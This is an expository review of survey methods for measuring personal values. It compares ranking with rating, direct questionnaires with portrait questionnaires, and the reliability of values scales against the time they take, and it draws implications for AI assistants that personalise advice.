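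## Do ranking and rating give the same priorities?

When researchers average the answers of a large group, ranking and rating put values in nearly the same order. The two methods agree less well about individuals, and they can give opposite results about which values go together. Researchers who compared the methods in the 1980s concluded that ranking was probably better, while those who compared them in 1996 favoured rating. Much of the disagreement arose because the teams judged the methods by different criteria.

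### The 1980 General Social Survey experiment

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American adults, included an experiment on Kohn's 13 qualities that parents may want in a child. Researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three forms. Two forms used Kohn's ranking procedure and differed only in whether the items said "he" or "a child". On the third form, people rated each quality separately on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

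Alwin and the psychologist Jon Krosnick compared the answers of 655 parents who ranked the qualities with those of 318 who rated them. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, the two average orders were almost identical, with a Spearman rank correlation of .966. Honesty came first and proper behavior for a boy or girl came last in both orders, and no quality differed by more than two places between them.

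| Quality | Parents who ranked it in their top three | Parents who rated it extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obedience | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Self-control | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Neatness and cleanliness | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Acting as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% |

Parents who rated the qualities called an average of 4.4 of them extremely important, but parents who ranked them could put only three at the top. A quarter of parents gave even the least popular quality the highest rating.

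Ranking and rating produced different relationships between the values. In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of one dimension, so parents who ranked curiosity and good judgement high tended to rank obedience, manners and neatness low. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity were two separate dimensions with a correlation of .678, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

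Alwin and Krosnick then tested how well they could predict a parent's position between self-direction and conformity from occupation, education, income, race and religion. These explained 44 per cent of the variation in the rankings and 27 per cent in the ratings. Education was the best predictor with both methods. In the rankings, Protestants valued self-direction less than people who were neither Protestant nor Catholic. The difference was reversed in the ratings, but too small to distinguish from zero.

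The researchers took these results as evidence for ranking, but their standard already favoured it. They expected social background to predict self-direction because earlier studies, all of which used rankings, had found that it did. The published article, *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985), concluded more cautiously that the methods gave similar average orders but different underlying structures.

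### How a habit of rating everything highly changes the picture

Alwin and Krosnick suspected that the positive correlation came from differences in how people use a rating scale. The table shows four imaginary parents. Two use the top of the scale and two use lower numbers, but in each pair one parent prefers self-direction and the other prefers conformity.

| Parent | Self-direction | Conformity | Would rank first |
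|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | Self-direction |
| B | 4 | 5 | Conformity |
| C | 3 | 2 | Self-direction |
| D | 2 | 3 | Conformity |

The two columns of ratings correlate at .6, mostly because A and B give higher numbers than C and D. Every parent puts one value above the other, but a researcher who looked only at the correlation might conclude that self-direction and conformity go together.

We can calculate how strong the habit would have to be to produce the correlation of .678. Suppose people's real concerns for the two values correlate at *ρ* and vary equally, and a general habit with *v* times as much variance adds the same amount to both ratings. The ratings will then correlate at (*ρ* + *v*) / (1 + *v*). The habit must have 3.7 times the variance of the real concerns if their correlation is −.5, and 2.1 times if it is zero. That is a lot for a habit of answering, so some of the correlation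 may be real. Some parents may expect more of their children in every respect.

The habit can also explain part of the gap between 44 and 27 per cent. The researchers analysed the difference between self-direction and conformity, which removes the general level of the ratings. But that difference is zero for a parent who rates everything 5, whatever the parent's education or job, so many such parents would weaken the link with social background.

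Critics of ranking reply that its fixed total distorts the correlations in the other direction. Hino and Imai (2008) describe this objection in political science. Jan van Deth compared both methods in a 1981 Dutch election study and preferred ratings unless researchers could deal with this distortion.

The fixed total has a substantial effect even with 13 qualities. Five of them express self-direction in the 1980 ratings, and three express conformity. If parents ranked all 13 at random and a researcher added up the scores for each group, the two totals would still correlate at about −.43. Alwin and Krosnick's statistical model allowed for the fixed total, but in such a model any single dimension must have two opposing ends. Still, the fixed total can't explain why curiosity went with good judgement instead of neatness. The rankings are therefore good evidence that parents distinguish self-direction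 from conformity, but they don't reliably show how strongly the two conflict.

### Leaving out people who rated most qualities alike

If people who avoid choosing cause the discrepancy, it should shrink when researchers leave those people out. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) reported that it did, and concluded that ranking may be the better method. An earlier technical report, *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), gives detailed results for the same ratings, but with parents and non-parents combined.

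They added a separate factor for each person's general tendency to rate highly, assuming this tendency affected every quality equally. This alone turned the correlation between self-direction and conformity slightly negative. They then removed more and more of the people who had given many qualities the same rating.

| People left out | Share of people remaining | Correlation between self-direction and conformity | Strength of link between education and self-direction |
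|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | −.12 | .15 |
| Rated all 13 alike | 90% | −.12 | .22 |
| Rated 12 or more alike | 85% | −.23 | .23 |
| Rated 11 or more alike | 79% | −.27 | .27 |
| Rated 10 or more alike | 70% | −.35 | .28 |
| Rated 9 or more alike | 58% | −.43 | .31 |
| Rated 8 or more alike | Under 58% | −.47 | .35 |

The ratings did come to resemble the rankings, but leaving out only the people who rated everything alike didn't change the correlation. The researchers had to discard 42 per cent of the sample to bring it to −.43, and a developer can't discard that share of users.

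The selection may have produced some of the change. People who rate self-direction far above conformity, or the reverse, are unlikely to give nine qualities the same score, so they stay in the sample while people who value both equally drop out. Those who remain will show a stronger opposition between the two values than the population does. Krosnick and Alwin found that the spread of scores on each value changed little as the sample shrank. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the mix of people could still have changed.

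### The same people ranking and rating 42 values

Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same participants rank and rate 42 values. Participants also reported their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged how ethically acceptable 74 behaviours were. The researchers tested 36 links, 18 between a value and an attitude that should be related, and 18 between the importance of honesty and people's judgements of a dishonest behaviour.

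Overall, ratings predicted the attitudes and judgements better than rankings did. The researchers divided participants into three groups by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to predict better than rankings in the two groups that distinguished least between values, the people whom advocates of ranking most want to push into choosing. If these people had clear priorities and were merely avoiding the effort of reporting them, their rankings should have predicted their attitudes better than their ratings did.

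Half of the 36 links concern one value, honesty, so anything unusual about how people rank or rate honesty could affect 18 results. Ranking 42 values also means ordering 861 pairs, which is far harder than making the eight picks in Kohn's procedure. The study may therefore show only that ranking works badly on very long lists.

### Why both results can be right

Alwin and Krosnick tried to predict whether a parent leaned towards self-direction or conformity, while most of the tests by Maio and colleagues concerned one value at a time. Someone who cares a great deal about honesty will probably condemn a lie, even if they care still more about their family. Their rating of honesty records this concern, but their ranking puts honesty below family. The ranking therefore makes them seem to care less about honesty than someone who cares little about either value but slightly prefers honesty.

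If this explanation is right, rankings should do well when the outcome involves a trade-off, and some evidence from politics supports this. *Checking for Systematic Value Preferences Using the Method of Triads* compared conventional ratings of five political values with choices from sets of three, the method Jacoby used. The choices explained more of the variation in ideology, party identification, approval of the president and voting than the ratings did. Voters often have to accept less of one value to get more of another, so a comparative measure suits the outcome. But the method of triads presents each pair of values three times, and some of its advantage may come from the extra answers cancelling out random errors.

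Two comparative methods can also disagree. In Jacoby's 2006 survey, the importance people gave equality helped predict whether they were liberal or conservative when he measured it with repeated choices, but not when he used the simple ranking. For freedom, the reverse was true. He could not explain the difference. A study that tests only a few values could therefore favour one method partly by chance.

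In the 1980 experiment, separate groups ranked and rated, so nobody could check whether a parent who ranked obedience first would also have rated it highest. Maio and colleagues could check this because everyone did both tasks, but the first task can affect the second. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) cites one study in which people gave lower ratings if they had ranked the values first, and another in which ranking first led them to distinguish more between values when rating them.

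Both teams also judged the methods by comparing people with one another. They asked, for example, whether parents with more education valued self-direction more than other parents did. A developer instead needs to know whether a user whose two values conflict will act on the one with the higher score. A method could separate liberals from conservatives well and still predict poorly what a particular liberal would do when freedom and equality conflict.

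### Whether individuals keep the same order

Earlier studies of the RVS found that rankings and ratings agreed closely when averaged across people, but much less for each person. *The Measurement of Values for Children* attributes the difference mainly to ties in the ratings. Ties are hard to avoid on a short scale. Someone who rates 13 qualities on five points must tie at least 11 of the 78 pairs, and someone who gives nine of the qualities the same rating ties at least 36. Moors and colleagues cite two other studies in which the methods agreed about the values people cared about most and least, but not about those in between.

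Their own experiment separates real disagreement between the methods from people's ordinary inconsistency. In 2012, 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel answered questions about 17 aspects of a job on two occasions, at least two months apart. The researchers assigned them at random to rank both times, rate both times, rank and then rate, or rate and then rank. They ranked by picking the three most important aspects and the least important one, and rated on a five-point scale.

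Moors and colleagues sorted people into groups with similar priorities, after allowing for differences in how highly they rated everything. Both methods produced one group that emphasised the work itself, such as using their abilities and having responsibility, and another that emphasised pay, hours and job security. The researchers estimated that fewer than 4 per cent of people who switched methods moved from one of these groups to the other. For each group, though, only 71 per cent of the people placed there by their first ratings were in the matching group when they later ranked.

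Ranking and rating can agree about the broad group but disagree about a single value. In the group that emphasised pay and conditions, good pay came first of the 17 aspects when people ranked them but only fourth or fifth when they rated them. The researchers suggest that people feel free to rank pay near the top because everyone has to earn a living, but feel awkward about rating it above everything else. They could not test this explanation. A career assistant that used such answers to advise people in this group could look for higher pay or for pleasant colleagues, depending on the format.

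### What a tie means

Researchers treat tied ratings in opposite ways. If people rate values equally to avoid choosing between them, ranking reveals priorities that the ratings didn't show, but if they consider the values equally important, ranking makes them report priorities they don't have.

Krosnick and Alwin have some evidence that people give similar ratings to avoid effort. People with less education varied their ratings less, as we would expect if some found the task hard and chose an easy answer. But parents, who had more reason to think about the qualities, distinguished between them no more than people without children did, and by one measure slightly less. A parent who has thought hard may conclude that honesty, responsibility and consideration are equally important. Krosnick and Alwin accept that some equal ratings may reflect people's real preferences.

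Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, object to the common practice of deleting respondents who give the same answer throughout. They show that better questions can produce more identical answers, because some people really do have the same view of every item. Suppose a parent considers all 13 qualities very important but has a 10 per cent chance of ticking the wrong box each time. The chance of 13 identical answers is then 25 per cent. If clearer wording cuts the chance of a mistake to 5 per cent, the chance of identical answers rises to 51 per cent. A researcher who deletes such answers would therefore throw out more honest people when using the more accurate questionnaire.

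In the Dutch experiment, some people barely distinguished between the aspects of a job when rating them. When they later had to rank them, about 29 per cent fell into the group focused on the work itself, 45 per cent into the group focused on pay and conditions, and 27 per cent into a group focused on social aspects of work. The proportions for everyone who did both tasks in that order were similar, at 31, 44 and 25 per cent. The ranking may have revealed ordinary priorities that these people had all along, or they may have picked at random. Random picks could produce a similar spread because the statistical model relies more on the overall size of each group when a person's answers fit none of them clearly. The researchers would have needed to ask the same people to rank a second time to tell these explanations apart.

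Jacoby's repeated choices come closer to such a test. In 2006, 70 per cent of people made choices that formed a single order, but some of them may have done so by chance. In *The Democratic Strategist*, Scott Winship discussed an earlier survey of Jacoby's in which one-fifth of people gave inconsistent orders. He argued that if people choose at random when they have no preference, about a third of those surveyed had no true order.

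The arithmetic supports his estimate if those people chose at random between every pair. Four values form six pairs, so there are 64 possible sets of choices, and 24 of them give a consistent order. Someone choosing at random would therefore look consistent 37.5 per cent of the time and inconsistent 62.5 per cent of the time. If a fifth of all respondents were inconsistent, then 32 per cent chose at random (20 ÷ 0.625). The same reasoning gives a little over a third for the 2006 survey.

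Even this may be too low, because the test can't detect a single tie. If someone cares equally about freedom and equality and puts both above everything else, either choice between them fits a consistent order. Jacoby's check of whether people answer the same pair consistently is better at finding such ties, and nobody in 2006 passed it for every pair. Many people probably have an order with a few ties, which neither a full ranking nor a set of nearly identical ratings describes well.

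### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out what ties mean, researchers would have to ask people to choose between the values they had rated equally. Several hundred people could rate 13 values and rank them some weeks later, with half doing the tasks in the opposite order. As in the Dutch experiment, other groups would do the same task twice, to show how much people's answers change when the format stays the same.

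Each person would then face three different dilemmas for each of several pairs of values. They would have rated the values in some pairs equally, and those in others one point or several points apart. The dilemmas would have to be balanced so that people in general chose each side about half the time. Using different dilemmas would prevent people from repeating a remembered answer and make it less likely that one detail of a story decided the result.

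If a person who rates two values equally has no preference between them, they should favour the same one in all three dilemmas only about 25 per cent of the time, and their ranking should not predict which one they choose. If they do have a preference, they should usually favour the value they ranked higher. Everyone who rates 13 values on a five-point scale leaves at least 11 pairs tied, so 300 people would supply at least 3,300 ties to choose from. Researchers could then estimate how often people prefer one of two values they rated equally, and whether this happens more among people who rate nearly everything alike.

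The same participants should also judge actions that involve only one value, such as how wrong a particular lie is. If rankings predicted the dilemmas better and ratings predicted these single judgements better, the studies' different criteria would explain much of the conflict between the 1980s studies and Maio and colleagues. If ratings predicted both better, even for pairs of values that people had rated only one point apart, there would be little reason to make users rank their values.

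## Does asking indirectly change the answer?

When people complete both the SVS and the PVQ, the group's average scores put the ten values in nearly the same order on both questionnaires. Each individual's two sets of results match less closely, although measurement error probably explains much of the difference.

### How to read the matrix

Psychologists often compare questionnaires with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in more than one way. Here the traits are Schwartz's ten values and the methods are the SVS and the PVQ. If both questionnaires measure conformity, people who score high for conformity on one should also score high on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also expect scores for different values to correlate less strongly, which they call discriminant validity. Without this second check, two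 questionnaires could seem to agree just because some people rate everything highly.

A full matrix also includes the correlations between different values on the same questionnaire. If conformity and tradition correlated strongly within the PVQ but weakly across the two questionnaires, some of the correlation within the PVQ would probably come from its format.

Schwartz compared the questionnaires among about 200 Israeli students, who completed a 29-item PVQ as well as the SVS. He adjusted the correlations for each student's average rating on each questionnaire. Here are the results for four of the ten values:

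| | SVS conformity | SVS self-direction | SVS stimulation | SVS hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ conformity | .44 | −.28 | −.27 | −.30 |
| PVQ self-direction | −.40 | .63 | .38 | .12 |
| PVQ stimulation | −.42 | .27 | .70 | .49 |
| PVQ hedonism | −.25 | .13 | .18 | .50 |

The diagonal, from .44 at the top left to .50 at the bottom right, shows how strongly scores for the same value correlate across the two questionnaires. Across all ten values, these correlations range from .44 for conformity to .70 for stimulation. Each is higher than any of the 18 correlations between that value on one questionnaire and a different value on the other. The margin is sometimes tiny, though: SVS hedonism correlated at .50 with PVQ hedonism and at .49 with PVQ stimulation.

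Schwartz concluded that the questionnaires measure largely the same values and that the method has only a minor effect. He reported nearly the same findings from 321 German students and a group of students in eastern Ukraine.

Even with correlations of this size, the two questionnaires often rank individuals differently. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the questionnaires would rank two randomly chosen Israeli students in the same order 75 per cent of the time for stimulation and 65 per cent of the time for conformity. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

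### How much of the disagreement is measurement error

Random errors weaken the correlation between two sets of scores, so two questionnaires could measure the same value and still score many people differently. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For conformity, the observed correlation is .44, and the reliabilities (alphas) are .63 on the SVS and .48 on the PVQ. If the alphas are accurate, conformity scores without random error would correlate at .44 / √(.63 × .48) = .80.

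Applying the same correction to all ten values gives some strange results:

| Value | Observed correlation | SVS alpha | PVQ alpha | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .63 | .45 | .53 | 1.29 |
| Tradition | .50 | .53 | .37 | 1.13 |
| Power | .60 | .65 | .50 | 1.05 |
| Security | .67 | .70 | .64 | 1.00 |
| Stimulation | .70 | .72 | .76 | .95 |
| Universalism | .55 | .62 | .57 | .93 |
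| Benevolence | .55 | .67 | .61 | .86 |
| Achievement | .53 | .76 | .52 | .84 |
| Conformity | .44 | .63 | .48 | .80 |
| Hedonism | .50 | .76 | .79 | .65 |

Three of these correlations exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. With only 200 students, chance could easily explain the 1.05 for power, but it is less likely to explain the 1.29 for self-direction. The bigger problem is that alpha treats every difference between a person's answers to the items for one value as error. Both questionnaires measure power with items about wealth and items about authority, and someone who wants only one of these will answer the two kinds of item differently on both questionnaires. Alpha counts that difference as error, although it reflects a real preference that both questionnaires detected.

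A simplified example shows how this pushes the result above 1. Suppose each questionnaire has one item about wealth and one about authority. Let *a* be the correlation between the two wealth items, and also between the two authority items. Let *b* be the correlation between any wealth item and any authority item. Then:

- each questionnaire's alpha is 2*b* / (1 + *b*)
- the two power scores correlate at (*a* + *b*) / (1 + *b*)
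- the corrected correlation is (*a* + *b*) / 2*b*, which is above 1 whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

If *a* is .5 and *b* is .3, the alphas are .46, the power scores correlate at .62 and the corrected correlation is 1.33. The corrected value exceeds 1, which would be perfect agreement, even though the matching items agree only moderately.

The Israeli students' PVQ scores for power correlated at .84 over two weeks, far above the alpha of .50. If their SVS scores were equally stable, correcting for change over time instead of inconsistency between items would lower the corrected correlation for power from 1.05 to .71. Measurement error could therefore account for all of the disagreement about power or only a modest part of it, depending on which of the two we count as error.

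The result for hedonism is harder to explain as measurement error. Its items were consistent on both questionnaires, with alphas of .76 and .79, but the corrected correlation is only .65. One reason may be that students whose PVQ answers showed a taste for excitement also tended to score high for hedonism on the SVS, as the first table shows. If such a student asked an assistant to plan a holiday, it might suggest a comfortable hotel based on the SVS scores but a mountain trek based on the PVQ scores.

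### Group averages and the place of achievement

To compare the questionnaires at the group level, Schwartz correlated the ten average scores from the SVS with the ten from the PVQ. The correlation was .95 for the Israeli students and .99 for the German students. In Italy it was .83, but there a representative sample completed the PVQ, and a smaller sample of 235 different people had completed the SVS a year earlier. Some of the discrepancy may therefore not be due to the questionnaires.

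Important differences can remain even when the correlation is .95. Among the Israeli students, achievement ranked third of the ten values on the SVS but sixth on the PVQ. Its average was only slightly below benevolence's on the SVS (4.47 and 4.60) but much further below it on the PVQ (3.94 and 4.63), even though the PVQ scale has fewer points.

If scores for benevolence and achievement were normally distributed and unrelated, about 54 per cent of the students would score higher for benevolence on the SVS, and about 70 per cent would on the PVQ. At least one student in six would then rank the two values in opposite orders on the two questionnaires. In Park and colleagues' study, such a change would have reversed the matching advisor's recommendation about the birthday party.

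The cause may be the wording rather than the indirectness. Students who cared about success may have rejected the portrait of someone who "likes to impress other people" because they disliked showing off. A direct question with the same words might have lowered their scores just as much. Schwartz later reworded this portrait.

### Matching the items more closely

Bouman and colleagues reduced this problem by turning each item of a direct questionnaire into a portrait with similar content. The questionnaire was a short version of the SVS that environmental psychologists use to measure four kinds of values: biospheric (concern for nature), altruistic, hedonic and egoistic. For example, "enjoying life" became a portrait of someone for whom it is important to enjoy life's pleasures. People rated the direct items from −1 to 7 and the portraits from 1 to 7.

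In the first study, 53 Dutch adults completed both versions online in random order. In the second, 155 Dutch secondary school students aged 14 to 18 completed both on paper, with questions about climate change in between. About half the students saw the portraits first.

| Value | Study 1: correlation between versions | Study 1: alphas (direct, portrait) | Study 2: correlation between versions | Study 2: alphas (direct, portrait) |
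|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biospheric | .79 | .88, .88 | .78 | .87, .88 |
| Altruistic | .66 | .63, .68 | .67 | .63, .76 |
| Hedonic | .71 | .78, .78 | .66 | .83, .67 |
| Egoistic | .77 | .74, .71 | .65 | .70, .69 |

Neither version was consistently more reliable. The order of the four averages was the same in both versions and both studies, with hedonic values highest and egoistic values lowest.

After the standard correction, all eight correlations are between .89 and 1.06. The biospheric results are the most informative because the biospheric items are close in meaning, so alpha should be a better guide to their reliability. The corrected biospheric correlations are .90 and .89, which suggests that the two versions measure almost the same thing, though format may have a small effect.

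For hedonic values, the corrected correlations are .91 and .89, compared with .65 for hedonism in Schwartz's study. Closer wording between the two versions may explain much of the difference. But Bouman and colleagues did not adjust their scores for each person's average rating, so people who gave high ratings on both versions may have made the agreement look stronger.

Some individual items agreed poorly between versions. In the first study, the correlation was only .31 for being influential and .36 for enjoying life. Bouman and colleagues suggest that people may have worried less about how they came across when answering the portraits, but also consider chance a likely explanation. The second study supports the chance explanation, since the same items correlated at .52 and .47 in a larger sample.

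The researchers also tested how well each version predicted people's views and behaviour. In the first study, biospheric scores correlated with seeing oneself as an environmentally friendly person at .61 on the direct version and .75 on the portrait version. Neither version was consistently better at predicting 11 habits, such as leaving lights on or turning down the heating, and most of those correlations were weak. The second study gave mixed results for biospheric values:

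| What the students reported | Direct | Portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Support for government spending on the environment | .70 | .62 |
| Feeling guilt or pride about their own environmental behaviour | .61 | .57 |
| Belief that climate change is a relevant topic | .51 | .54 |
| Saving energy | .34 | .39 |

Participants in the first study slightly preferred the portraits. Of the 51 who compared the versions, 22 found the portraits easier, 10 found the direct items easier and 19 had no preference. The results for comprehensibility were similar (22, 9 and 20), but the preference was weaker for clarity (21, 14 and 16). A developer surveying similar adults might choose portraits to make the task a little more pleasant, but could not expect them to predict behaviour better.

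### Whether portraits make people more candid

Bouman and colleagues repeat Schwartz's argument that portraits reduce self-presentation. They also cite research in which people who reflected on their values changed their ratings, and the new ratings were less predictive. If direct questions prompt more reflection than portraits do, they could change the priorities they are meant to record.

Researchers usually study self-presentation with a social desirability scale, which includes flattering claims that are unlikely to be entirely true, such as always obeying the law. In *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997), which Schwartz cites in support of value questionnaires, 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students completed one of these scales and a value survey. The study appeared before the PVQ, so the survey was presumably a direct one.

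The researchers tested two explanations for any link between social desirability scores and value ratings. If people were merely trying to look good, those with high social desirability scores should have rated values in general as more important and moved their own ratings towards those of the people around them. The researchers found weak evidence for the first effect and none for the second. If the link reflected real differences in values, those people should have cared more about social harmony, and so given more weight to conformity, security, benevolence and tradition and less to values such as power and pleasure. Both samples supported this. Schwartz later summarized the tendency to look good as unrelated to reporting that values are important. That summary is accurate only for values in general and leaves out the links with particular values.

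Portrait questionnaires also show such links. In *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values*, 73 Italians completed the 21-item PVQ and a scale that separates impression management, a deliberate attempt to look good, from honest but flattering beliefs about oneself. People who scored higher on impression management gave less weight to power (a correlation of −.36) and achievement (−.28), and more to universalism (.28) and benevolence (.26). Flattering beliefs did not correlate significantly with any of the four values. Because the researchers had centred the PVQ scores, the results can't show whether people who scored higher on impression management exaggerated their concern for others or played down their ambition.

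Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, gave several value questionnaires to 224 Italians. Impression management was again more closely related to conservation and concern for others than to openness and self-interest. They interpret this mainly as a real difference in values, the interpretation also given in the 1997 study, and note that there is little evidence on the subject.

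A social desirability scale can't settle the matter, because a person who really is considerate and law-abiding will also score high on it. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* reports on two groups of army officer trainees, of 57 and 62 people. They scored higher when applying for the programme than when researchers retested them three years later, as we would expect if applicants try to look good. But they also largely kept their positions relative to one another, so the scales seem to measure lasting differences between people as well.

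None of these results shows that portraits make people more candid than direct questions do. To show that, researchers would at least need to find that the same people's SVS scores correlate more strongly with impression management than their PVQ scores do. Even then, the wording of particular items could explain the difference.

The Italian study of 73 people also used a less transparent method, the timed sorting task. Participants sorted words about power, universalism and importance as quickly as they could. If they were faster when power and importance shared a response key, the researchers inferred that they associated power with importance. A second task did the same for achievement and benevolence. Scores on these tasks were not significantly related to impression management.

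The timed tasks also gave different priorities from the PVQ. On the PVQ, participants put benevolence first of the four values and power last, but on the timed tasks they showed, on average, no preference between the values in either pair. Each timed task compares two values, so the matching PVQ measure is the difference between a person's scores for them, such as power minus universalism. From the study's published correlations, we estimate that this difference would correlate with the timed task at only about .31 for power and universalism and about .29 for achievement and benevolence. The timed tasks were quite reliable (.91 and .81), so random error in them can't explain most of the disagreement.

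A more indirect method can therefore change the answer a great deal, but it isn't clear that the new answer is better. How quickly someone links success with importance may depend partly on how often they have seen the two together, regardless of what they think of success. But the paper also describes an experiment by Dentale and colleagues in which people divided imaginary money between themselves and someone else. Scores on the timed task were related to how people divided the money, while questionnaire scores were related only to how they said they behaved. A user who wants an assistant to help them live up to their considered goals might still prefer the questionnaire.

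### Changing one feature at a time

The comparisons between direct questions and portraits change several features at once:

| Feature | SVS | PVQ |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the item is about | The respondent | Another person |
| What the respondent judges | Importance | Similarity |
| Wording | An abstract term with a short explanation | One or two sentences about a person's aims |
| Answers | Nine points, from −1 to 7 | Six, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" |
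| First step | Choose the values at the top and bottom of the scale | None |

Bouman and colleagues matched the content of the items, but they acknowledge that the wording and scale still differed, so they could not say why people preferred the portraits. They defend the lopsided scale as a consequence of asking directly. That is a good reason to use the scale in practice, but it doesn't help isolate the effect of asking indirectly.

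The European Social Survey's coordinating team suggested a direct question. Schwartz was willing to include it in an experiment but rejected it for the main survey, partly because nobody had checked whether it measured the same ten values. The team's pilot experiment tested only the wording of the portraits, not the effect of describing another person.

A cleaner experiment would use the same sentences in both versions and change only the person. Some respondents would read "It is important to me to be rich" and say how well it described them, while others would read "It is important to her to be rich" and say how much she was like them. Both groups would have six equivalent answers to choose from. Other groups would rank the same statements or portraits, giving four versions in all:

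| | Rate each item | Rank the items |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about oneself | Direct rating | Direct ranking |
| Portraits of another person | Indirect rating, as in the PVQ | Indirect ranking |

No comparison between the SVS and the PVQ includes the last version, in which people would rank the portraits from most to least like themselves. This version would show whether forced choice separates people's values when the items are concrete and do not ask about importance directly. The portraits would need to be worded equally strongly, so the word "very" would have to appear in all of them or none.

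Everyone would answer again a few weeks later, some using the same version and others switching from statements to portraits or the reverse. If people's first and second scores agreed as closely among those who switched as among those who didn't, asking indirectly would have made no detectable difference to individuals' scores. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from .80 to .70, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, far more than Bouman and colleagues had.

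The same experiment could test self-presentation without a social desirability scale. Researchers could tell half of each group that their answers were anonymous and the other half that an employer, or the company behind an AI assistant, would see them. Those who expect their answers to be seen would probably give more weight to benevolence and less to power. If portraits make people more candid, this difference should be smaller for portraits than for statements about oneself.

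## How much reliability costs in time and effort

Longer questionnaires usually give more reliable scores, but they take more of respondents' time and attention. The short versions in common use are reliable enough to describe groups, but one person's scores still contain a good deal of random error. A developer who wants to advise individuals has to decide how many extra questions the added accuracy is worth.

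### How reliable the instruments are

The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the values that each instrument measures.

| Instrument | Respondents | Test-retest correlations | Alphas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS, 10 values | About 200 Israeli students | – | .45 to .76 |
| PVQ with 29 items, 10 values | About 200 Israeli students | – | .37 to .79 |
| PVQ, before the 21-item version | Israeli students | .66 to .88 over two weeks | – |
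| PVQ, before the 21-item version | German students | .62 to .82 over six weeks | – |
| PVQ with 21 items, 10 values | 11,128 people in six countries | – | .39 to .75 |
| PVQ with 57 items, 19 values | 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups | – | Adequate for 15 values in the vast majority of groups |
| PVQ with 57 items, 19 values | 9,590 people in China | – | .47 to .81 |
| Early version of Rokeach's rankings | American students | Adequate for comparing groups, over seven weeks | – |
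| Best-worst scaling, 20 values | 2,875 Australians | .42 to .75 over two years | – |

Schwartz reports reliability results for the SVS and the older versions of the PVQ. Israeli students' PVQ scores were much more stable over two weeks (average correlation .81) than their alphas would suggest (average .58). The alphas probably understate reliability because the items are so varied. The two-week correlations probably overstate it because some people remember their answers and others habitually choose high numbers.

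With the 57-item version, Schwartz and Cieciuch could reliably measure two more values in most of the 49 groups, leaving two that they could not. In China, where Wang and colleagues found an average alpha of .69 across the 19 values, humility had the lowest (.47).

There is less evidence about rankings. Hollen tested early versions of Rokeach's two lists of values on psychology students in 1966 for *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (1967), a thesis that Rokeach supervised. Hollen concluded that the rankings could distinguish between groups but were too unreliable for studies that correlate individuals' values with something else. Values near the top or bottom of a student's list moved less than those in the middle. However, *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites three later studies in which rankings of Rokeach's values were slightly more stable over time than ratings of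 the same values.

Over two years, Lake and colleagues' best-worst scores for values were less stable than the same people's personality trait scores from a rating questionnaire, for which the average correlation was .75. People's values may have changed more than their traits, or the best-worst choices may have contained more random error. Stability also depended on how important the value was to the person. For power over resources, the correlation was about .92 among people who gave it high priority and .25 among those who gave it low priority. Lake and colleagues argue that measurement error can't easily explain this, because best-worst questions should be least accurate for values in the middle, whereas stability usually rose steadily with importance. A developer can therefore rely more on a user's highest priorities than on the rest of the profile.

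### Why two items give a low alpha

The 21-item PVQ measures most values with only two items, so its alphas depend heavily on how closely each pair matches. In the six countries, hedonism had the highest alpha (.75) and tradition the lowest (.39). These alphas imply a correlation of .60 between the two hedonism portraits and .24 between the two tradition portraits. Both hedonism portraits describe someone who wants to have fun. One tradition portrait describes a modest person and the other a person who follows family or religious customs, and many people are only one of these.

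A third portrait about having fun would raise the alpha for hedonism, but a developer would learn almost nothing new from it. Alpha can also be high when items have much less in common, provided there are enough of them. Schwartz combined the six portraits for security, conformity and tradition into a single conservation score. These portraits correlated at only .32 on average, but their alpha was .74, almost the same as for the two portraits about fun.

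Schwartz admitted that he did not know how much reliability to require of a two-item scale. Instead, he mapped the correlations among all the items and accepted a value's score if its items fell together on the map. He added that even values with low alphas had related to other variables much as the theory predicted. Such evidence can justify using the scores in research on groups, but it doesn't show that one person's scores are accurate enough for a program to act on.

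### What a more reliable profile would cost

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a scale's reliability changes with its length. If a scale has reliability *r* and researchers make it *n* times as long with items of the same quality, its reliability becomes *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). To raise it from *r* to a target *R*, they need to make the scale *n* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)) times as long.

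Suppose a two-item scale has a reliability of .50, close to the figures for power and self-direction in the six countries. To reach .80, the scale has to be four times as long (.80 × .50 / (.50 × .20) = 4), or eight items. Measuring ten values would then take 80 items instead of 20.

The table extends the calculation to other lengths. The times are based on Schwartz's estimate of five to six minutes for 21 items, or 14 to 17 seconds each. The last column shows how often the scores would put two of a person's values in the right order, if we ignore ties and assume that people's real scores for the two values are normally distributed, unrelated and equal on average.

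| Items for each value | Reliability | Items for ten values | Minutes | Two values in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | 10 | 2–3 | 70% |
| 2 | .50 | 20 | 5–6 | 75% |
| 3 | .60 | 30 | 7–9 | 78% |
| 5 | .71 | 50 | 12–14 | 82% |
| 8 | .80 | 80 | 19–23 | 85% |
| 18 | .90 | 180 | 43–51 | 90% |

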